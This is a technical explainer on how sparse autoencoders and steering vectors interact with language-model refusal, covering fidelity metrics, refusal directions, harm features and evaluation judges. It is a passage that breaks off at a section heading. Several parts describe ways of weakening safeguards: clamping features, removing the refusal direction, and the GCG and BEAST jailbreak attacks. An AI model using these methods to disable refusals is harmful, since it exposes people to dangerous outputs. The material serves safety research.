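# How interpretability tools that modify activations affect a language model's safety

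## What does it mean to attach an interpretability tool to a running model?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model between the prompt and the reply. It works with the model's activations, the long vectors of numbers that the model computes at every layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each vector contains information that the earlier layers have computed about the text so far. Some interpretability tools copy activations out so that a person can inspect them. Others change the activations while the model runs, either to test what part of the computation does or to make the model behave differently.

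Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but a safety test run without an interpretability tool doesn't establish how the model will behave with one. Once a tool modifies the model's activations, the model may or may not keep refusing, and it may become easier or harder to trick. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 70 billion parameters that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The results could be different for the largest commercial systems.

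### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Between the layers runs a single vector per token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026),

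$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ stands for the layer's two parts, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward network (an MLP) that works on each token separately. The vector is long but not enormous. Among the models that Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with, it has 2,304 entries in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 8,192 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

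This design makes intervention easy. Each layer contributes by adding a vector to the stream, so a vector that a researcher adds has the same form, and nothing marks it as coming from outside the model. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so a change at layer 20 of a 40-layer model is part of the input to all twenty layers that follow.

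### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in the stream rarely mean anything by themselves. The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses, which are the starting point of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If both are right, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, and the task is to identify them.

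A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. Researchers train it separately, on activations collected from a finished model. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad e = h - \hat h.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into $z$, a much longer vector with one entry per feature, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of those entries to zero. The decoder builds the reconstruction $\hat h$, an approximate copy of $h$. Each feature $i$ corresponds to one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, its direction $d_i$, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum, $\hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. The reconstruction error $e$ is the part of $h$ that this sum does not capture.

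SAEs for open-weight models commonly have between 16,000 and 131,000 features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. One feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. Another fires on bugs in program code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. The team also found features connected with deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such features alone.

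If an autoencoder has more features than dimensions and is trained only to reconstruct its input, it could learn to copy that input perfectly and reveal nothing. Most of $z$ therefore has to be forced to zero, and three methods of doing this are common.

The oldest adds a penalty to the training objective. Templeton and colleagues minimised

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2,$$

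in which $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert_2$ the autoencoder could cheat, with tiny feature values and correspondingly huge directions. This is an L1 penalty: it charges for the total size of the feature values. It therefore also pushes down the features that ought to be active, and their values come out systematically too low, a bias known as shrinkage.

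TopK sparse autoencoders don't use the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). The researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it.

JumpReLU gives the encoder a threshold $\theta$, learned in training. It leaves entries above $\theta$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero, whereas ordinary ReLU keeps every positive entry, however small. According to *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), the purpose is a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

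L0 is the average number of active features per token. One published SAE for Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 features and an L0 of 73. At a fixed dictionary size, a lower L0 makes the code easier to read but usually makes the reconstruction of the activation less accurate. Some error remains in practice. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

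### Four ways to connect a tool

How much the error matters depends on how the researcher connects the SAE, or any other tool, to the model. There are four basic arrangements, and people often call all of them "running the model with an SAE".

| Arrangement | What the later layers receive | With no edit made | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | $h$ | $h$ | probes, feature dashboards |
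| Substitution | $\hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ | $h - e$ | an SAE spliced into the forward pass |
| Error-preserving edit | $W_{\mathrm{dec}}z' + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e$ | $h$ | feature clamping |
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | $h$ | steering vectors |

A **read-only** tool copies the activation $h$, and the model continues with the original. The simplest is a linear probe, a fixed vector $p$ whose product with the activation, $p\cdot h$, scores some concept. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses such a probe and can read it during generation without running an SAE. A feature dashboard is a page showing the passages on which one SAE feature fires. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20 passages for each feature and also sampled passages at weaker levels of activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) connects the two tools by treating an SAE as a large set of linear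 probes that do not yet have labels.

A read-only tool cannot change a refusal, because the computation that produces the refusal never includes the tool's output. But Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could respond reliably to something in the text and still have no function in the model. To find out whether it has one, a researcher has to change the feature rather than just read it, and watch what happens.

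**Substitution.** Saiyed and colleagues place the SAE in the path of the computation. They encode the activation $h$ at one layer, decode it, and pass the reconstruction $\hat h$ to the later layers in place of $h$. They don't change the model's weights or edit any features, but the later layers still receive a different input, $\hat h = h - e$. The reconstruction error $e$ depends on $h$, so it differs from token to token. If $e$ contains some of the information behind a refusal, substitution removes that information. We can't tell from the formula whether it does, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

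**Error-preserving edit.** The researcher computes $z$, changes chosen entries to get $z'$, decodes, and then adds the original error back. With no entry changed, $z' = z$ and

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e = \hat h + (h - \hat h) = h,$$

which is the original activation exactly, however bad the SAE is. A poor SAE may still offer poor features to edit, but its mere presence costs the model nothing.

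Templeton and colleagues did this by clamping features, which means holding a feature at a chosen value on every token of every input. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping could also get around the model's safeguards. They usually had to push features beyond their natural range to get an interesting result, but values about a hundred times the observed maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Anthropic later steered 29 features of the same model, chosen for their connection with social bias and political ideology.

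In **steering**, the researcher adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the stream. Researchers often compute this vector by taking the average activation on texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that do not. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) instead uses the decoder direction $d_j$ of one selected SAE feature. *Right Token, Right Time* ranks features by how much more active they are on texts with the target behaviour than on neutral texts, and builds its vector from the decoder directions of the top-ranked features.

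A small example with made-up numbers shows how the arrangements differ. Suppose the activation is $h = (2.0,\ 1.0)$ and the SAE reconstructs it as $\hat h = (1.8,\ 0.7)$, so the error is $e = (0.2,\ 0.3)$. A probe leaves the activation at $(2.0,\ 1.0)$, while substitution passes on $(1.8,\ 0.7)$. Now suppose a researcher raises by 1 a feature whose direction is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. If the researcher adds the error back, the later layers receive $(2.6,\ 1.8)$, which is the original activation plus the feature's direction. If the researcher leaves the error out, the later layers receive $(2.4,\ 1.5)$, which combines the intended edit with the loss of $e$. If the model then refuses less often, the researcher can't tell from that run alone which change was responsible.

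### Why a fixed change to features is a fixed vector

Steering and error-preserving edits look like different techniques, since only the edit seems to need an SAE at run time. For a large class of edits they are the same operation. Suppose the researcher adds a fixed amount to each chosen feature, the same on every token, and collects those amounts in a vector $\delta$. Then $z' = z + \delta$, and the later layers receive

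$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z+\delta) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + h - (W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}) = h + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\delta.$$

The terms in $z$ and the biases cancel, leaving a constant vector, $v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\delta$. This result depends on the decoder being affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The encoder can be arbitrarily nonlinear because it drops out of the calculation.

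In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues derive this for CC-Delta, a defence that shifts selected features, and check it numerically. They steered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, once through the full SAE and once with the precomputed vector. The resulting activations differed on average by less than two parts in ten million, but the SAE route took 13 to 29 times as long per token. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) also precomputes the vector when steering single features. It multiplies a feature's direction by the feature's maximum activation and a chosen strength, stores the product, and adds it during generation.

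Clamping feature $i$ to the value $c$ adds $(c - z_i)\,d_i$ to the activation. The direction of this change is fixed, but its size varies by token because $z_i$ does. SAE features are off most of the time, though, and where $z_i = 0$ the change is $c\,d_i$. So on most tokens, clamping a rarely active feature also amounts to adding a constant vector. An edit stops being equivalent to adding a constant vector if the tool resets to zero any feature value that the edit pushes below it, since the size of the change then depends on where each value started. No constant vector reproduces substitution either, because the error that substitution removes differs for every activation.

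This somewhat weakens the claim that SAE-based steering is interpretable. The SAE helps a researcher choose a vector, but the model receives only the vector. Its side effects depend on how the later layers process it, regardless of the feature's label. *Right Token, Right Time* predicts that a direction built from a few selective features will be less entangled with unrelated attributes than one built from raw averages. That is reasonable, but the algebra does not guarantee it, and a vector chosen for its effect on tone or topic could still have a component that affects refusal.

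### Refusal, compliance and attack

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models, after the main training run, to refuse requests such as instructions for building a bomb. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests, worded openly and without tricks, that get a harmful answer. The opposite failure is over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request, such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer. Any test of a tool needs to measure both, because a tool that made a model refuse everything would reduce harmful compliance to zero but leave the model useless.

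A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a harmful answer when it would have refused the plain request. Assogba and colleagues distinguish wrapper attacks, which embed the original request word for word in a template, from re-writer attacks, which paraphrase or completely recast it. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when the attacker uses a jailbreak. A tool can move ASR and harmful compliance in opposite directions, because a model may answer more plain harmful requests but resist a particular attack better.

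Both rates depend on the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. Saiyed and colleagues used two trained classifiers, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier, and a list of stock refusal phrases such as "I can't help" or "I must decline". On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the mean ASR of their unmodified models was 23% according to the HarmBench classifier, 45% according to WildGuard and about 96% according to the phrase list. A phrase list counts any reply that contains none of its phrases as a successful attack, even if the reply is evasive or worthless. ASR figures from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a change of a few points under one judge may disappear under another.

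Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. A white-box attacker has the model itself, and can inspect its internal values and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can be a white-box attacker. The experiments on SAEs repeatedly use two white-box attacks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses gradients to optimise a string of tokens that the attacker appends to a harmful request. BEAST uses beam search to find such a string, guided by the model's output probabilities instead of gradients.

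These attackers can optimise a string against the bare model and then try it on the model with the tool attached, or they can optimise against the combination from the start. They can do the latter even with an SAE in the forward pass, because gradients flow through its encoder and decoder as they do through any other layer. The two procedures give different success rates for the same model, and a low rate for strings made against the bare model is little evidence that the combination would resist an attacker who knows the tool is there.

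## How much is lost when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation?

Researchers have standard measures of how much a model degrades when substitution removes the reconstruction error $e$, and by some of them a good SAE degrades it very little. But these measures are averages, mostly over web text, so a model can still score well on them when it no longer refuses some requests it used to refuse.

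### Four measures of fidelity

The cheapest measure is variance explained, often written $R^2$. It compares the squared error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar h$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 0 for one that always outputs the mean activation. Computing it doesn't require running the rest of the model, so it doesn't measure how reconstruction errors affect later layers. An SAE can drop a direction that a later layer depends on and still score almost as well, if activations vary only slightly along that direction.

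The other measures require running the whole model with the reconstruction in place of the activation. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, measured in nats. The rise in next-token loss is the average loss with the SAE, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$, minus the average loss without it, $L_{\mathrm{base}}$.

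Loss recovered puts that rise on a percentage scale:

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{base}}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss when the researcher replaces the activation with zeros. Zeroing wrecks the model, so the denominator is large and high scores come easily. One of the SAEs that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained for a small chat model recovered 96% of the loss. The rise behind that figure was 0.39 nats, which means that the probability of the correct token typically fell by about a third. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, recall a starker case from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*: with an SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

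KL divergence compares the two models' full lists of probabilities. If $P$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the modified model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every token. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers it to loss recovered. Two models can give the correct token the same probability and disagree about all the others, and loss recovered would then be perfect. One reader of the post objected that differences on the other tokens may be noise that nobody needs to preserve. Where refusal is concerned, Gurnee's position seems the better one. A test text rarely contains the refusal that the model would have given, so a loss computed on that text barely changes when the refusal becomes less likely.

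Averaging KL divergence over tokens can still hide a large change at an important token. Suppose one token in 10,000 is where a model starts to refuse, and substituting the reconstruction causes a divergence of 5 nats there and none elsewhere. The average is then 0.0005 nats, which would look negligible.

### A worked example

Take an activation with only three entries, $h = (3,\ 1,\ 0.5)$, and an SAE that reconstructs it as $\hat h = (3,\ 1,\ 0)$. The squared length of $h$ is $9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25$ and that of $\hat h$ is 10, so the reconstruction keeps 97.6%. (If the mean activation were zero, this would be the variance explained.)

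Now suppose a later layer triggers a refusal when

$$0.2\,h_1 + 0.1\,h_2 + h_3 > 1.$$

The score is $0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.2$ with the original activation, and the model refuses. The reconstruction lowers the score to $0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.7$, and the model no longer refuses. Adding the error $e = (0,\ 0,\ 0.5)$ back restores the score to 1.2.

The problem here is the error's direction, not its size. An SAE that returned $(2.5,\ 1,\ 0.5)$ would have the same squared error, 0.25, but the score would be 1.1 and the model would still refuse. With layer weights $w = (0.2,\ 0.1,\ 1)$, substitution lowers the score by $w\cdot e$, where $e$ is the activation minus its reconstruction. The drop depends on how far the error points along $w$, which variance explained doesn't measure.

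A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a random error is almost perpendicular to any particular $w$. It typically changes the score only $1/\sqrt d$ times as much as an equally long error along $w$ would, which is 1/48 for Gemma-2-2B ($d = 2304$). If SAE errors were like random noise, a small error would be fairly safe for refusal and most other behaviors.

### Are the errors like random noise?

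Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, an early model whose residual stream has 768 entries. For each token, Gurnee drew a random vector exactly as far from the activation as the reconstruction was. Gurnee then ran the model once with the reconstruction and once with the random vector, and compared the KL divergences over 2 million tokens.

The reconstructions did much worse than the noise, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the output of attention blocks rather than the residual stream, the ratio was lower, at 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage wasn't the cause, because the KL divergence was almost zero when Gurnee rescaled the original activation to the length of the reconstruction. Errors accumulating across a text didn't fully explain the gap either, because the ratio stayed above two when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token.

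The damage also varied from token to token. Gurnee compared each token's reconstruction with 500 random vectors and found that many reconstructions did about as well as the random vectors and many did far worse. Some tokens were consistently hard across layers, with no obvious pattern and no correlation with how common the token was. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a specific behaviour has survived.

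Gurnee offered several explanations without choosing between them. The comparison may be unfair, because real activations occupy only part of the space, while the noise spreads over all of it, including directions that have little effect on the model. The L1 penalty may keep the SAE from representing things that need many features at once, such as position in the text, which GPT-2 encodes in about 20 dimensions. Some of the model's representations may be nonlinear, so no sum of directions captures them. The SAEs may also have had too little training, or GPT-2 may be unusual. A commenter suggested that the gap could be a good sign, because if an SAE has found the directions the model uses, its errors will lie along them and disturb the model more than noise does. Gurnee replied that every reconstruction should then do much worse than noise, and many did not.

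Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether uniform noise was a fair comparison. They replaced it with the difference between two other activations, either real ones from elsewhere in the data or synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance. They reproduced Gurnee's gap with uniform noise, but it mostly disappeared with the more realistic perturbations, although the result varied considerably between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a similar result. GPT-2 responded to an activation moving gradually towards an SAE reconstruction much as it did to one moving towards a real activation, with a small systematic shift that suggests the reconstruction loses some information.

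"Pathological" was probably too strong a word for GPT-2. Lee and Heimersheim made a fairer comparison and found that an SAE error disturbs the model about as much as a random mixture of things the model represents. Their finding doesn't make the reconstructions any less harmful, and such a mixture could easily have a component along a direction like $w$.

### How much of the error is predictable?

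If the errors aren't random, researchers may be able to say what they consist of. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much a linear function of the activation could predict about the error, using SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B.

A single fixed vector $a$, chosen so that $a\cdot h$ approximates $\lVert e\rVert^2$, accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size between tokens. Predicting the error itself is harder, since it needs a matrix $B$ such that $Bh \approx e$. Depending on the SAE, the best such matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the error. The predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from $h$, so the matrix was not just undoing shrinkage.

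The SAE's error has a linear part, $Bh$, and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part seems to contain features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks as the SAE gets wider. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the SAE got wider, and fell somewhat in other layers. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but barely changed the nonlinear part.

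The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues restored one part of the error and left the other out, each part recovered next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. If a small SAE reconstructs harmful requests poorly, a larger one of the same kind may well do so too. This is an inference, because the experiments used general text rather than harmful requests. They also excluded the first 200 tokens of each passage, where SAEs do better, and a short chat request falls entirely within that range.

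Gurnee's SAEs and those of Engels and colleagues date from 2024, so their figures need measuring again before anyone applies them to SAEs from 2025 and 2026. The newer evidence is indirect, but it also indicates that reconstruction accuracy and preservation of the model's behaviour do not always improve together. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. On the 1.7B model, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed variance explained but generally reduced the rise in next-token loss. They did not compare their reconstructions with noise of equal size, so whether Gurnee's gap exists in these SAEs is unknown. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log and so weaker evidence, reports that $R^2$ improved with scale at fixed sparsity, while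 the model's behaviour was preserved less well. It attributes this to the growing variance of the activations, which is the denominator of $R^2$.

### Chat data and web text

An SAE learns features for what appears often in its training text. Ordinary web pages contain plenty of writing about bombs and terrorism, but very few examples of a chatbot refusing an instruction. Kissane and colleagues therefore trained two SAEs that differed only in their data. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on activations from the residual stream halfway through Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One used 400 million tokens of the Pile, a large pretraining dataset, and the other used the same number of tokens from chatbot conversations.

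| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on. The difference in loss recovered on chat data is small, though (96.2% against 95.1%), so someone who looked only at that measure might conclude that the choice of SAE hardly matters.

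The SAE's training data mattered a good deal for refusal. When the model refuses, it relies on a refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues passed the activations for 64 pairs of instructions through an SAE trained on chat data and one trained on web text, then recomputed the direction from each SAE's reconstructions. The chat SAE's version was much closer to the true direction, both in angle and in squared error. A single feature from the chat SAE also approximated the true direction better than 32 features from the web-text SAE combined.

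The chat SAE's most important feature for the refusal direction fired at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal. The web-text SAE's best-aligned feature fired on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, so it seems to represent mentions of harm more than refusal.

Researchers train many published SAEs on activations from a base model, the version before chat training, and then attach them to the chat model. To test whether this is a mistake, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one using chat data and one using web text. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than which model the activations came from.

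A base-model SAE is therefore not automatically unsuitable for a chat model, but an SAE trained on web text deserves suspicion, even if it was trained on the chat model itself. He and colleagues used chat models for their Qwen3 SAEs, but the text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and they measured fidelity on held-out pages from the same collection. They did find features that push those models towards refusing, but this is an easier test than substitution. A researcher can amplify a roughly aligned feature until it works, whereas substitution requires the reconstruction to preserve the whole refusal signal at its natural strength.

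The case study covers only one very small model, one SAE per dataset and an older SAE design with an L1 penalty. It also measured a direction inside the activations, not how often the model refused with the reconstruction in place. One of the case study's researchers had earlier noticed that the refusal direction was spread over many features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on pretraining text, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to Qwen. But Chen and colleagues cite Kutsyk and colleagues, who found that the transfer of base-model SAEs to chat models depended on the model.

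### Reducing the loss

Standard training rewards an SAE for matching the activation, and the model's output doesn't enter into it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train on the output instead. They pass the reconstruction through the rest of the model, whose weights stay frozen, and minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

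where the KL divergence is between the outputs with and without the SAE, and the second term is an L1 penalty with weight $\phi$. On GPT-2 small, at the same L0, this kept the rise in loss below 45% of what a standard SAE caused. Put the other way round, a standard SAE needed 69 active features per token to hold the rise to about 0.145 nats, and an end-to-end SAE needed 28. Training took two to three and a half times as long.

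Braun and colleagues warn that the SAE may produce the right output through different computations than the original model uses. The reconstruction no longer has to resemble the activation, and activations in the layers after the SAE did drift further from their original values than with a standard SAE. A second version of the method penalizes this drift. It kept most of the gain and reduced the drift to nearly the level of a standard SAE. This could matter for refusal, because computations that work on web text might fail on harmful requests, which the SAE wasn't trained on.

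*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a method that takes less compute. It trains the SAE on the squared error for most of the run and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. The method rescales the KL term at every step so that it counts as much as the squared error. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the model with and without the SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels and did worse at the sparsest, with 20 active features. Some scores on interpretability tests rose and others fell.

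Chen and colleagues keep the SAE fixed and change the model. They add small trainable matrices to the frozen weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and train them on 15 million tokens so that the model with the SAE matches the original model's predictions. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the two. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers. The method also helps when several SAEs are inserted at once, which quickly increases the damage. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

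They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, which gives a more tangible idea of the cost.

| Model | Original | With SAE | With SAE, model adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

Adaptation recovered between a quarter and a third of the lost points. Loss improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens, so a remedy can evidently improve the average and still harm a particular behaviour.

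Combining the remedies helps little. Karvonen added adapters after the short fine-tune and got almost no further improvement, which suggests that these methods all correct the same easily fixed error. The rest of the gap, often more than half of it, remains.

None of the three papers reports a test of refusal. Braun and colleagues used GPT-2 small and a tiny model trained on children's stories, neither of which was trained to refuse. Karvonen measured loss and interpretability scores, and Chen and colleagues measured those as well as general capabilities and steering. Chen and colleagues' method also complicates safety testing because it changes the model's weights, so a refusal rate measured afterwards describes a slightly different model. Karvonen's fine-tune leaves the weights unchanged and takes little enough compute to repeat on conversations that include refused requests. Comparing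 refusals before and after such a run, with the SAE in place both times, would be more useful than a more precise figure for loss recovered.

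## Does the replacement change which harmful requests a model refuses?

A chat model's refusals depend on a small part of each activation, and replacing the activation may damage that part. In the most direct test so far, five of six models gave fewer harmful answers when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, and the sixth gave more. It is less clear that the five refused more often.

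### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested what the refusal direction does. This is the difference of averages that Kissane and colleagues tried to reconstruct. For a set $H$ of harmful instructions and a set $B$ of harmless ones, at the same layer and token position, it is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x).$$

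Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English, mostly cancels.

A difference of averages could merely correlate with refusal, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether $r$ causes it. When they removed the part of each activation that lies along $r$, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions too.

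Let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1, so that $\hat r\cdot h$ measures the refusal signal in an activation $h$. Substitution lowers this signal by $\hat r\cdot e$, just as it lowered the score by $w\cdot e$ in the earlier worked example. When $\hat r\cdot e$ is negative, substitution strengthens the signal, so the same SAE could weaken refusal of one request and strengthen it for another.

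Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how accurately SAEs reconstruct the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. They compared published SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, trained on the base model, with copies they trained further on chatbot conversations. The published SAEs' reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original direction, an angle of about 31 degrees. Further training raised the similarity to 0.98, or about 11 degrees. Saiyed and colleagues also used Gemma Scope SAEs, but with a smaller dictionary.

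Next-token loss did not reveal the difference. On harmful requests in chat format, the loss was 5.65 nats without an SAE and between 5.37 and 5.64 with the published SAEs, depending on the layer, so by this measure the reconstruction was as good as the original or better. But this loss is computed on the user's request, not the model's reply. The cosine measures only an angle, so it doesn't show whether the refusal signal became weaker or stronger.

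### Separate features for harm and refusal

Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are different steps, and SAEs can partly separate them. Yeo and colleagues looked for features behind refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical injury. They found some features that mattered in every category (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama), which they call refusal features, and others that mattered only in some, which they call harm features. Changing the refusal features affected refusal more than changing the harm features did, even within the harm features' own categories.

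They then tested whether the harm features activate the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many randomly chosen features lowered it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The refusal features were most active on the special markers at the end of the user's turn, just before the reply.

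*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a similar result by Zhao and colleagues (2025). They extracted a harmfulness direction from the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it.

Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction could interfere with refusal in two ways. An SAE that drops the features for one type of harm might weaken only those refusals, while one that distorts the activations at the end of the user's turn might affect all refusals. The second risk seems greater for SAEs trained on a base model and ordinary web text, because such text rarely contains chat markers. This is an inference from where the refusal features activate, and nobody has tested it by substituting the reconstruction at those tokens alone.

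Later work treats the single direction as an approximation. *Minionese* cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those where a model declines because it lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. But steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The researchers' SAE results suggest this is because all 11 kinds share a core set of refusal features, while other features shape the style of the refusal.

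In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of the network write the refusal direction into the residual stream, counting each attention block and each MLP as one component. In four models with about 2 to 24 billion parameters, intervening on 28% to 48% of the components before a chosen layer had 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening on the stream itself. About half of the stream's entries accounted for most of that effect.

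Refusal is thus fairly concentrated, and an SAE may replace activations that are important to it. In Gemma-2-2B, Saiyed and colleagues inserted their SAE within a layer of the point where Siu and colleagues found refusal easiest to influence. A model might still keep refusing after the substitution removes part of the signal, because other parts of the model can also contribute to refusal. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small, the components outside the main set also had a noticeable effect. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports redundant refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

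### What happened to plain harmful requests

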